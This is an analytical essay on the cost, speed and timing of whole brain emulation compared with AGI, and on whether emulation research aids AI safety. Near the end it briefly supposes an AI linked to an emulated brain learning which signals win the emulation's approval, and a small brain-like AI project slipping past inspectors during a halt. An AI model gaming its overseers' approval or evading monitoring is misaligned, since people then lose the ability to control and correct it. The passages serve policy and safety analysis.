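The memo concludes that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, but its figures for memory suggest that this is optimistic. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the chip read and rewrite about 64 bytes. Because these bytes are scattered around its memory, the chip works at only 10 to 30% of its top speed. If neurons fire once per second and engineers have deleted half the synapses, this takes 30 to 90 microseconds per step. That is just about fast enough for human speed, and perhaps for twice human speed, but not for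 five times. The cost per hour of work would then be closer to $20,000–40,000 than to $8,000.

Hanson, by contrast, expects emulations to run much faster than humans, according to Foresight Institute. These calculations do not rule that out, because he suggests the age of emulations could begin in the next century, with much better hardware. Dividing the work among more chips could also speed up emulations. Updating the neurons at 100 times human speed would take about 230,000 H100s, and updating the synapses would take more.

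Communication might be less of an obstacle than the table suggests, because signals also take time to travel through a real brain. In the fly model, a spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next neuron. Such delays would let chips holding distant parts of the brain exchange spikes about every ten steps instead of every step. Direct electrical junctions have almost no delay, so the neurons they join would need to be on the same chip. Very fast emulations therefore seem possible in principle, but the first ones would probably run at roughly human speed.

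### Compared with people and AI

The memo assumes a senior professional costs $200 an hour. At $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of work, an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a living person with the same abilities.

The gap with AI is wider. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the document costs three to nine cents. A human-speed emulation that spent four hours writing it would cost $160,000, roughly two to five million times as much. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the emulation, because many AI models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the AI's document may not be as good. But even if the AI's document cost a dollar, the emulation's would cost 160,000 times as much.

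The 20,000 H100s that one emulation needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy used 8 to 16 chips. If each copy of a future model needed 100 chips, the same chips could run only 200 copies.

To match the professional's $200 an hour at human speed, an emulation would have to fit on 100 chips, with less than half a bit of memory per synapse. Alternatively, hardware could become cheaper. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that the price of memory was falling tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, closing a 40- to 200-fold gap would take eight to eleven years.

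Memory, however, has improved more slowly than processors. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Cheaper hardware would also reduce the cost of AI, so emulations could become competitive with people but not with AI.

### How many emulations could run

The memo also estimates how many emulations the world's AI chips could run if each emulation needed 20,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up the computing power of different chips.

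| End of year | World stock, in H100-equivalents | Emulations using every chip | Emulations using 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

The chip stocks are projections from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast. A difference of one million H100-equivalents would change the maximum by 50 emulations. If each emulation needed 40,000 chips, all the maximums would halve. H100-equivalents measure computing power, but memory is the limit, so the results also depend on how much memory newer chips have.

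The Colossus cluster, with its original 100,000 H100s, could hold five emulations at the memo's central estimate, or two if no synapses were deleted. Owners of such clusters would have to give up a great deal of AI work to run them. The first emulations would therefore be few, even if copying the files cost almost nothing. A large population would need much cheaper hardware or a much smaller model.

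### Purpose-built hardware

Some engineers build neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by placing memory beside the circuits that use it and working only when spikes arrive. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 75 Hala Points, and matching the number of synapses would take about 1,300. A mouse brain, with about 170 billion synapses, would need one or two. These comparisons cover only size, since these systems mostly use simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues note that more detailed neurons are hard to simulate in an event-driven way because their voltages change continuously.

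A less radical design would combine ordinary processors with much more memory. The event-driven model needs about 5,000 H100s for arithmetic but up to 40,000 for storage, so most of the processors' capacity would be idle when the emulation ran at human speed. Chips with eight times as much memory could remove this mismatch and cut the cost by up to a factor of eight, if the extra memory were cheap and could keep up with the spikes.

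The chips would also need fast connections to each other. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Andregg said that estimates often omit communication, and that networking equipment cost about $10 for each gigabit per second. In the worst case, every signal to a synapse would cross between chips as a separate 64-bit message. At one spike per neuron per second, that would require 11 million gigabits per second and about $110 million of equipment, which is less than a fifth of the price of a leading supercomputer. Andregg expected the computing requirements to fall over the following five to ten years, and thought that a circuit-level simulation might be enough.

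### The parity condition

At the same workshop, Jacob Cannell of Vast.ai, a company that rents out computing power, argued that emulations would be economically viable only if their total cost was no higher than that of AGI. He divided this cost into scanning, imaging and running the model. The condition can be written as:

F ÷ H + r ≤ a

Here F is the one-off cost of making the emulation, H is the total hours that all its copies work, r is the running cost per hour of work, and a is the price of the same work done by AGI.

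Copying makes the first term small because it spreads the cost of the scan over more hours of work. If 1,000 copies worked continuously for five years, a $4 billion scan would add only about $90 to each hour of work, far less than running costs of thousands of dollars an hour. With a single emulation over the same period, the scan would add about $90,000 an hour, more than twice the memo's central estimate of the running cost.

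Emulations would also have to compete with AGI whose running cost would keep falling. The memo argues that AGI could transform the economy only if it cost little more than human labour, which would put its cost at a few hundred dollars or less. It also gives reasons to doubt that emulations could ever catch up. Evolution had to build brains from slow biological materials, and much of what a brain does, such as controlling the body, is irrelevant to office work. An emulation copies these inefficiencies, whereas AI developers can avoid them. Distillation might remove some of them, but AI developers could use the same techniques to make their own models cheaper.

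The parity condition applies when customers care only about the work. Some people would pay more to continue their own lives, and Cannell listed continuing one's life as a separate reason to pursue emulation. He also discussed paying for expensive uploads in advance if they helped ensure that AGI behaved as intended.

Others might want a particular person's judgement. A thousand hours would cost $8–40 million on the memo's figures, which a government or large company could afford for a very important decision. But if the original person were alive, they could do the same work for about $200,000. The higher price makes sense only if that person is dead or unavailable, or if the customer needs several copies at once or an answer sooner than one person could give.

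## Forecasts of emulation and of AI

If emulations arrived before AGI, they would not have to compete with it on price. Most forecasts put emulation decades after AGI, but they rely heavily on judgement and use different definitions of both.

### Sandberg's model

In a 2014 paper, Sandberg built a Monte Carlo model to estimate when human emulation might arrive. Such a model draws its uncertain inputs at random thousands of times and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg's gave a median date of 2064, which writers sometimes wrongly credit to the 2008 roadmap.

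Each of the model's 100,000 runs drew the following at random:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons (around level 5 on the roadmap's scale);
- a budget for computing of between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a future path for computing power per dollar, fitted to historical data and eventually levelling off;
- a year in the following three decades when industrial-scale research on brain scanning begins;
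- the time from then until scanning works, typically about ten years;
- the time until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model, which Sandberg treated as far more uncertain.

Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies is ready:

arrival = max(computing date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

The model gave a 2.4% chance of emulation by 2040, 25% by 2053 and 75% by 2080. Computing was the last technology to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

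These dates assume that emulation arrives eventually, so they exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. If those runs are included, the chance of emulation reaches 50% only in the early 2070s, when 62.5% of the successful runs (50 ÷ 80) have achieved it.

The results also depend heavily on the curve for computing power. Using an older set of data moved the median to 2059, but left computing too weak for emulation in 51% of runs. Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that Sandberg had assumed the cost of computing would approach a permanent floor by about 2040. But when Sandberg fitted a curve that never levels off, the median moved later, to 2115, because the long-run trend is slower than the rapid progress after 2000.

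More recent estimates suggest that computing is less of an obstacle than the model assumed. The roadmap estimated that level 5 would need 10²² operations per second, roughly 3,500 times the 3 × 10¹⁸ or so that $1 billion buys at the price of the supercomputer El Capitan. But the 2025 estimate for neurons with five compartments is 1.4 × 10¹⁹, only about five times what $1 billion buys, and an event-driven version might need less. If that level of detail is enough, the date of emulation depends mainly on scanning and neuroscience.

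If computing is the last requirement to be met, $1 million buys at most one human emulation at first, whereas the same money might buy hundreds straight away if neuroscience is last.

Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

### Other dates for emulation

Schons gives earlier dates in his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, based on technological trends and conversations with experts. He calls them optimistic.

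| Brain | Date | Cost | How far it could slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | Not stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten more years, ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years, ten times the cost |

The later dates depend on the small-animal emulation succeeding. With the full delay, a human emulation could take until the late 2090s, so Schons and Sandberg disagree less than their headline dates suggest. The human budget also depends on prices falling, since Schons estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with current equipment. With the essay, he released the Brain Emulation Guesstimator, an interactive version of his cost and timeline model.

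Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Copying a particular person would take longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets Schons as also meaning a model with frozen weights, which could not learn. That is less clear, because Schons lists plasticity among the requirements for any viable emulation.

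Other estimates fall in the same broad period. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation was probably a few decades away. Hanson has suggested that the age of emulations could begin within about a century, which is too imprecise to compare with forecasts of AGI. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) examined whether people could build a whole brain emulation by 2063. It named tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain as one of the two greatest uncertainties. Recordings from inside living human brains still reach only about a hundred neurons at a time.

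Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has one of the latest dates, November 2073. That was the combined estimate of the 173 people who had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) by October 2025. A group of 41 users expected the first emulation to cost about $7,600 per hour of experience, with a range of $138 to $381,000. The memo's central estimate of $40,000 on present hardware is well inside that range.

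Some participants in Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop were far more hopeful. McIntyre claimed that a year and $100 million would be enough to scan every synapse in a human brain. Work on smaller brains does not yet support this claim. Three years after the workshop, nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in that detail. The US National Institutes of Health programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033.

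### Forecasts of AGI

In October 2026, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. They expected a "weakly general" system, which has to meet a lower standard, in September 2027. These forecasts can change quickly. In July 2026, users expected the first general system in October 2032.

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Only the late end of that range overlaps much with the forecasts of emulation. Sandberg's model gives emulation almost no chance of arriving first if AGI arrives in late 2030, and a little under a 25% chance if AGI arrives in 2050.

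### Which would come first

A simple example shows how two uncertain dates combine. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and emulation in 2045, 2065 or 2085. If the two dates are independent, each of these nine combinations is equally likely:

| | Emulation in 2045 | Emulation in 2065 | Emulation in 2085 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2030 | AGI first by 15 years | AGI first by 35 years | AGI first by 55 years |
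| AGI in 2040 | AGI first by 5 years | AGI first by 25 years | AGI first by 45 years |
| AGI in 2050 | Emulation first by 5 years | AGI first by 15 years | AGI first by 35 years |

Emulation comes first in one combination out of nine, or 11%. In the other eight, AGI leads by an average of 29 years.

But the dates are not independent, because AGI could do much of the research that emulation needs. If emulation followed AGI by five years unless it had already arrived, AGI's average lead in the eight combinations where it comes first would fall from 29 years to five. Emulation would still come first in only one combination out of nine, because this help would not be available until AGI arrived.

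Weaker AI could change whether emulation or more advanced AI arrives first if it sped up brain research more than AI research. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, Google's tracing software, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. He doubts that AI will speed up the whole project nearly as much, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. AI companies can also use their own systems to write code and run experiments, with fewer physical delays than in brain research.

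The two dates could also move together because of shared causes, such as a chip shortage or a long recession that delayed both technologies. If, in the example, both always came at their early, middle or late dates together, emulation would never come first. If emulation came early whenever AGI came late, perhaps because money moved from one to the other, emulation would come first a third of the time. So the same dates for each technology are compatible with any chance from zero to one in three that emulation comes first.

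Metaculus users think the chance is much lower than 11%. In October 2026 they gave mind uploading a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI. A year earlier, 434 people gave an average of 1.3% on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), which asks about the route to human-level digital intelligence.

The rules of the second question may make emulation look slightly less likely to win than it is. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* requires the emulation to be functioning, lasting and sane, and to simulate a human connectome directly. A rival AI has to match most or all core human cognitive abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question has no answer. This excludes futures in which AI stalls for several decades, where emulation has its best chance. But the exclusion would make much difference only if forecasters thought such a stall quite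 likely.

### Hanson's bets

Hanson has bet Joshua Fox, at even odds, that emulations will beat other kinds of AI. The loser will pay whatever $3,000 invested in a broad US share fund at the time of the bet has grown to.

The two men will settle the bet once human-level artificial minds control more computing power than human brains do. The winner will depend on which kind of artificial mind controls more of it at that point. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the world's 8 billion people have about 8 × 10²⁴ between them. The stock of AI chips projected for the end of 2026 can perform about 2.7 × 10²¹, around 3,000 times less. This gap could give emulation years to catch up after AGI arrives. Counting computing power also favours Hanson because emulations are inefficient. A single emulation on 20,000 chips would count for as much as 1,250 to 2,500 copies of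 an AI model.

Hanson reasons that complex systems which have adapted to their surroundings over a long time are very hard to replace. People rarely redesign a language, a city or a legal code from scratch, because the old one contains so much useful detail. The human mind is among the most intricate of these systems, and the economy has adapted to it. He therefore expects artificial minds that inherit all of this detail to have a big advantage.

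Language models weaken this argument, because they learn much human knowledge and habit from text without copying any brain. Hanson and Fox agreed to judge unclear cases by whether the winning AI is closer to a copy of one brain's cell connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals at the time. Current language models are much closer to the algorithms, so Hanson would probably lose the bet if they led to AGI and came to dominate.

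In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked Metaculus users to forecast another of Hanson's bets, on whether ems will come before AGI built from scratch ("de novo" AGI). In October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

### How long after AGI

If AGI comes first, the length of the gap before emulation matters more than the order. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most detailed estimate of that gap. It assumes that superintelligent AI has removed every obstacle that thinking can remove, such as proofreading and the design of experiments, leaving only physical work.

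| Step | Time | Why it takes this long |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
| Mouse validation | 2–4 months | Researchers must scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour, probably more than once |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Technicians must prepare, stain and image the tissue |

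If the steps run one after another, they take 7 to 20 months in total. The memo gives roughly six months, with about $10 billion of equipment, as the very optimistic case and more than a year as the realistic one.

The largest unknown is the number of measurements needed for translation. A million measurements of how neurons change would cost around $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Simulating the molecules would avoid the wait for neurons to grow, but at present it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. Even with good simulations, researchers would probably want at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulations against.

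Some of the steps could overlap. Researchers could scan mice while the neurons were growing, as the memo assumes elsewhere. Only running and checking the mouse model have to wait until the rules of learning are known. But if researchers scan early, the experiments might later reveal a molecule that the scan missed.

The human scan could also start before the mouse work had finished, if the aim were to emulate any competent human. Scanning destroys the brain, so a mistake is permanent, which is a very good reason to wait when emulating a particular person. But a project that had preserved several donated brains could try again after a mistake, though it would have wasted money and one of the brains. With this much overlap, the shortest route is translation followed by a check on the mouse model, which would take 4 to 13 months in total if the check took a month.

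Making the microscopes could lengthen the wait. Even with optics that do not yet exist, scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in three months would require 64,000 microscopes, costing $11–16 billion at current prices for the fastest suitable model. The memo's author thinks factories could make them fairly easily, but does not include the time this would take. Manufacturing could overlap with translation only if engineers already knew what resolution and stains the scan would need.

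Checking long-term learning would also take time. To see whether a mouse emulation still behaved normally after six months, researchers would have to simulate six months of its life, which would take about five weeks per attempt at five times normal speed. A cautious project might also want to test the method on monkeys before humans. For the human scan, it would need either a volunteer willing to die for it or a donor who had already died.

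The estimate starts from superintelligence, which Metaculus users expect about 28 months after a weak form of AGI. Combining their dates with the memo's 7 to 20 months would put the earliest human emulation between mid-2030 and late 2031, if someone started immediately and had enough money. A lag of about a year after superintelligence is therefore a reasonable estimate for a well-funded emergency project, but it is not a strict minimum or a forecast of what people will choose to do.

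Forecasters doubt that mind uploading will happen within five years of AGI. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (Aldred, 2024), users gave it a 1% chance in November 2025, which had risen to 4.5% by October 2026. They may expect translation to be much harder than the memo suggests, or they may expect nobody to spend billions on emulation once AGI can do the work more cheaply.

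### What could change the order

A long halt to AI development would help emulation most, but how long it would need to last depends on when it begins. If governments stopped AI progress now, emulation would still take over 20 years on Schons's optimistic schedule. If they stopped it once AI could do most scientific research, and let existing systems keep working, emulation might take only one or two years.

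Suppose a halt has the same chance h of collapsing in each month. The chance that it lasts long enough for emulation to arrive after T months is about:

e^(−hT)

A halt with an expected length of one year has a 37% chance of lasting the 12 months that a late start might require. With an expected length of five years, the chance is 82%. A halt would need an expected length of about 32 years to have a 50% chance of lasting 22 years, until 2048.

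A play-money prediction market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, put the chance at 38%, while Sandberg's model gives 25% by the same date. Very few people traded in the market, so its price is weak evidence. Its condition also includes futures in which AGI proves too difficult to build, where AI might help less with emulation than it would during a deliberate halt.

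More funding could bring emulation forward, though probably not past AGI if AGI is close. The field receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. According to the memo, even $1 billion would have almost no useful effect within five years, because new laboratories need time to hire and train people. Money could matter more over longer periods in Sandberg's model, where industrial-scale research begins at a random time before 2044. If it has not begun by 2026, the average starting date is 2035, so starting that year would bring scanning and neuroscience forward by about nine years.

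Money spent before AGI would do little to shorten the wait for emulation afterwards. The memo estimates that the whole field's work before AGI would save half a month if AGI were three years away, and three months if it were 20 years away. An extra $100 million would save about a week. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. AGI would quickly redo most of the intellectual work, and the most valuable preparation would be measuring how synapses learn, which is also the work people are least likely to finish without AGI.

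A low-fidelity method that worked could arrive much sooner, since it would not need a complete human scan. Whether it changed the order in which emulation and AI arrive would depend partly on definitions. A network trained on someone's words and coarse brain scans would not meet Metaculus's rule about simulating a connectome, and Hanson and Fox would probably count it as ordinary AI. The "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads" plan, which would be the first serious test, involves recording a mouse for about two years, so even a project that began at the end of 2026 could not test its finished model until about the end of 2028. That is less than two years before Metaculus users expect general AI, and the method would still have to work in people.

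## Arguments about the effect on AI development

The main reason to want emulations before AGI or soon after it is that they would have human motives. An AI company has to train its models to behave well but cannot be certain it has succeeded. A faithful emulation of a conscientious person would start with that person's conscience, and its owner could make as many copies as the hardware allowed. The copies could do research on AI safety or check the work of AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

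Critics of emulation research worry that, long before anyone emulates a person, AI developers might learn from the research how brains compute, which could bring dangerous AI sooner.

### Emulation as a platform for safe AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that competition to build AGI gives each developer a reason to neglect safety. Suppose one developer is four years ahead, as Salamon says the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and develops emulation first. If its emulated researchers think 1,000 times faster than humans, they have 4,000 years of thinking time before a rival catches up.

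This result depends almost entirely on speed. On present hardware an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so four years would give it at most 20 years of thinking time. The leader would also have to spend that time on safety rather than on making its AI more powerful.

Very fast emulations would find their computers slow. A one-day experiment would seem to last nearly three years to a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed. Salamon counts this as an advantage, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up whenever computers did, so they would have more time to think about each AI program they tested. That would help researchers who work mainly by reasoning much more than it would help safety research that involves training a model and studying the result.

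Emulations would also be easier to test than human staff. An owner could put one in a difficult situation, see what it did, then restore it to its earlier state and try again. The owner could then give it only the jobs in which it had proved reliable. Salamon compares such a system to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards could watch any inmate at any time, and accepts that moral objections might prevent the system's use.

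She does not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so emulation leads to AGI unless research stops. She thinks the world will eventually settle into one of four conditions: totalitarian rule, human extinction, or a rapid rise in machine intelligence that people either control or fail to control. On balance she thinks emulation would improve the odds of a good outcome. She is least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive before AGI.

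### One transition or two

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives an argument for developing AI before brain emulation. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) summarises and disputes it. The argument is that AI built from scratch would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because its designers would not have to keep the structure of the brain. People will therefore face a dangerous transition to such AI whether or not they emulate brains first. Emulating brains first would add a second dangerous transition, whereas AI that came first and went well would be powerful enough to keep emulations from becoming a serious threat when they arrived.

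Some simple algebra shows what emulation would have to achieve. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if living humans develop AGI without emulations, e the risk from emulation itself, and q the risk from AGI once emulations exist. Emulation first is safer if:

e + (1 − e)q < p

If p is 20% and e is 5%, q must be below about 15.8%, so emulations would have to reduce the risk from AGI by about a fifth to make up for the danger they added.

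Eth thinks they could. He expects e to be small because the world already contains billions of human minds and none has taken over. The brain's tangled design would also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, and psychologists already know something about screening people for antisocial tendencies. He expects q to fall because the people chosen for emulation would probably be unusually able and ethical. If the emulations ran fast enough, they could also give an AI far more feedback about human values than living people could. He also suggests connecting an AI directly to an emulated brain so that the person's wishes would guide it, which would be much easier than wiring an AI into living tissue.

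The feedback argument has weakened since 2017 because language models have learned a great deal about human values from text, without emulations. Developers still need to make sure that a model acts on those values, and more examples of what people want might not help with that.

The sum also leaves out the possibility that a project to build emulations produces a different kind of AI first. Suppose this has probability s, and that the resulting AI carries a 30% risk. Keep the other figures and let q be 10%, so that successful emulation gives a total risk of 14.5%. The attempt then makes the world safer only if:

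0.30s + 0.145(1 − s) < 0.20

This requires s to be below about 35%. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why people who agree that emulations would be useful can disagree about whether to pursue them.

### What partial success could teach AI developers

Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that emulation research would probably lead first to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's principles without reproducing its biology. He expected crude emulations with distorted, roughly human minds to come next, and a faithful copy of a particular person only later.

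He considered neuromorphic AI more dangerous than AI that mathematicians design from first principles, because its developers could make it work without understanding it. Eth also considers it the worst of the main routes to AGI, because it would be as messy as a brain but might lack compassion. He draws the relationship between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, as AI becomes more brain-like and harder to understand, then rises steeply once the AI is close enough to a person to have human values. A project aiming for AI with human values this way has to pass through the least safe stage first.

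That comparison looks different now because today's leading AI systems are not mathematically transparent either. Developers only partly understand what the large networks they train have learned. Brain-inspired AI could still be dangerous if it were more capable, but it would no longer displace a well-understood alternative.

Salamon points out that the three main requirements for emulation (computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also help brain-like AI. Participants in the 2023 Oxfordshire workshop knew of this concern, but the Foresight Institute reports no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would speed up AGI without helping safety.

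Some critics go further and argue that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will learn to reproduce a few of the mechanisms behind human intelligence long before they can reproduce all of them. AI companies have the money and staff to exploit each discovery. A complete emulation is so difficult that most projects would stall after the useful discoveries had spread but before anyone had a trustworthy digital person.

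A project might try to finish sooner by using machine learning to fill gaps in its data. David Dalrymple's plan for emulation within ten years, which he presented at the workshop, would use AI to infer missing values from scans of dead tissue and check the results against slices of human brain. The organiser of an online dialogue about the plan, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, thought it "huge if true". But the more of the model engineers train to perform well, the less reason there is to think it shares the original person's values. It might behave like the person for half a minute, then drift as learning rules that no human brain uses changed it.

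Secrecy could limit the spread of dangerous findings. At the same workshop Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI safety, stressed the need to keep technical insights about emulation confidential. That would be hard because the project would need thousands of workers, many suppliers and years of experiments, and just knowing that a method works can be enough to help a competitor.

Another way to limit the danger is to choose the research carefully. Wiring maps mostly record what an animal has learned, whereas AI developers would gain more from knowing how it learns, so some people who share the critics' fears still support mapping whole brains. They are especially interested in the regions that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion, because knowing how these drives work might help developers build AI with humane motives. Such maps might improve safety even if they never led to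 an emulation.

However, an emulation would need the brain's learning rules to work at a job for more than a few minutes, and those are the rules the critics want to keep from AI companies. Leaving them out would make the research safer, but the emulation couldn't learn and would have much the same uses as a language model.

### How much sooner AI would arrive

The 2026 memo on emulation and AI puts a number on the danger. It multiplies two estimates: neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The product is the fraction of a year by which the money would bring AI forward:

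0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The range is 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% figure is based partly on history. Of the 20 major ideas in deep learning that the memo classifies, neuroscience strongly influenced two, artificial neural networks (1958) and convolutional networks for processing images (1989). It had no meaningful influence on 13, including the transformer, the design behind current language models.

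*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, describes a survey that asked AI researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among respondents from conferences on general AI, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents who were among the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

A dollar spent on emulation research might still speed up AI far more than the average dollar spent on neuroscience in the past. Until recently, neuroscientists knew too little about how brains learn to offer AI developers much, and emulation research aims to fill that gap. If it were ten times as effective per dollar, the central estimate would rise to about eight days.

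The estimate also averages over very different outcomes. An expected gain of 0.8 days is equivalent to about one chance in 2,300 that the money brings AGI forward by five years. Someone who thinks that brains contain a few powerful learning principles, and that a good project might find them, could reasonably put the chance much higher. Flourish, a company with reported funding of $500 million, is already looking for the brain's core algorithm, so investors seem to see some promise in the idea. With Flourish also searching, a discovery by an emulation project might save AI developers less time, because someone else might soon have made it anyway.

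Neuroscience is less likely to have a large effect on AI development because AI is already ahead. If AGI arrives in late 2030, as Metaculus users expect, no discovery can bring it forward by five years. A project that began now would spend much of the remaining time building equipment and collecting data. Neuroscience could make a large difference only if existing methods of building AI stalled or governments restricted them. Emulation also has the best chance of arriving in time to help under those conditions, so the main benefit and the main danger tend to occur together.

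Emulation research could undermine a halt to AI development by helping someone work out how to write a program that uses the brain's methods efficiently. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, it might run on 15 H100 chips. Thirty years of human-like learning would then take 450 chip-years, or about 5,400 chips for a month if the work could be divided among them. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres might miss a project of that size.

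### Emulation well before AGI

Emulations would be most useful if they arrived decades before AGI. Governments and companies could copy their best researchers when no AI could do the same work. They would also have years to see whether emulations remained trustworthy, and could correct mistakes while the stakes were lower.

Copying researchers would speed up work on more powerful AI as well as on safety. If emulation doubled the pace of both, researchers would have done the same amount of safety work by the time AGI arrived as without emulation, but legislators would have had half as long to prepare. To gain from emulation, society would have to direct a larger share of research labour towards safety than it does now.

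Low-fidelity copies would make this case more dangerous. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that an imperfect emulation might do some human tasks but be alien in other ways. Without AGI to compete with, such a copy could be the cheapest software for a particular job, and companies might use it widely before anyone understood its motives. But forecasters think emulation has very little chance of coming first.

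### Emulation at about the same time as AGI

If the two technologies arrived together, there would be few emulations. One per cent of the AI chips projected for the end of 2026 could run about 20 of them. If they worked around the clock at human speed, they would do as much as 84 people working 40-hour weeks, at about 200 times the cost.

Such a small group would matter only for work that other people or AI systems could not do. A company might want many copies of one exceptional researcher, for example, or a judge it could reset to exactly the same state before each case. It could also ask an emulated person to react to thousands of proposed AI actions and use the answers as a reference for human values. But one person's reactions would be a poor guide to everyone's. Surveying living people is also cheaper, and it avoids the brain scanning that would kill the person being emulated.

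Connecting an AI to an emulated brain would be a more distinctive use of emulation, because engineers could read and change any signal in the brain. Nobody has shown that the emulated person would remain in control of the combined system. If the AI were much more capable than the emulation, it might learn which signals to send to get the emulation's approval.

An AI company might run thousands of models trained to predict what a trusted person would approve. These cheap, low-fidelity copies would solve the shortage of trusted people and could be useful for screening routine decisions. But they would lose the main advantage of an emulation, because the company would have to test them before trusting them, as with any other AI.

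### Emulation after AGI

An emulation that arrived a year or more after AGI would probably not affect how people built the first AGI systems. If AI development continued at full speed, AI would soon be far better than any emulated human at research, including safety research. Emulations might still matter to people who wanted to live longer, or who wanted human minds to take part in decisions about the distant future.

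Salamon suggests that a partly controlled AGI could help people to develop emulation, and the emulations could then help them to design more advanced AI safely. For this to work, people would have to stop improving AI once it was good enough to do the neuroscience but not yet beyond their control.

Such a halt might also free up hardware. If half of the chips projected for the end of 2026 became available, they could run about 1,000 emulations, equal to some 4,200 people working full time. That would be a substantial research workforce, especially if it consisted of copies of the best people in the field, but it would cost $40 million an hour. Living researchers could also use the halt, starting on the first day, whereas emulations would take about a year to arrive.

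In this case low-fidelity copies could help if they arrived months earlier, before the halt collapsed. They could do short tasks while researchers kept working on learning rules. Using them to design the next generation of AI would be much riskier, since the halt would be meant to avoid relying on minds nobody understood.

### The value of speed during a halt

Take the same simple model of a halt as before, with a monthly chance h of collapse and a building time of T months. If earlier research brings emulation forward by D months, it helps only when the halt would have collapsed during those D months. For a small D, the probability of this is about:

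hD e^(−hT)

The chance is low if the halt is very stable, because emulation arrives in time anyway, and also if the halt is fragile, because emulation arrives too late either way. It is highest when h = 1/T, so that the expected length of the halt equals the building time. The chance is then D/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

The memo estimates that $100 million of research before AGI would save about 0.3 months out of 12. The largest possible gain is therefore:

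0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

| Expected length of halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from arriving 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

Saving three months instead of nine days would raise the maximum to about 10%. But according to the memo, the whole field probably could not save that much time before AGI unless AGI were 20 years away.

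These gains apply only if a halt happens and emulations turn out to be useful, which the memo gives a 1% chance. In that case it assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. It takes 0.3% as a realistic gain from speed, since h is unlikely to have the ideal value. Multiplying the three gives the total benefit of the $100 million:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 3 in a million

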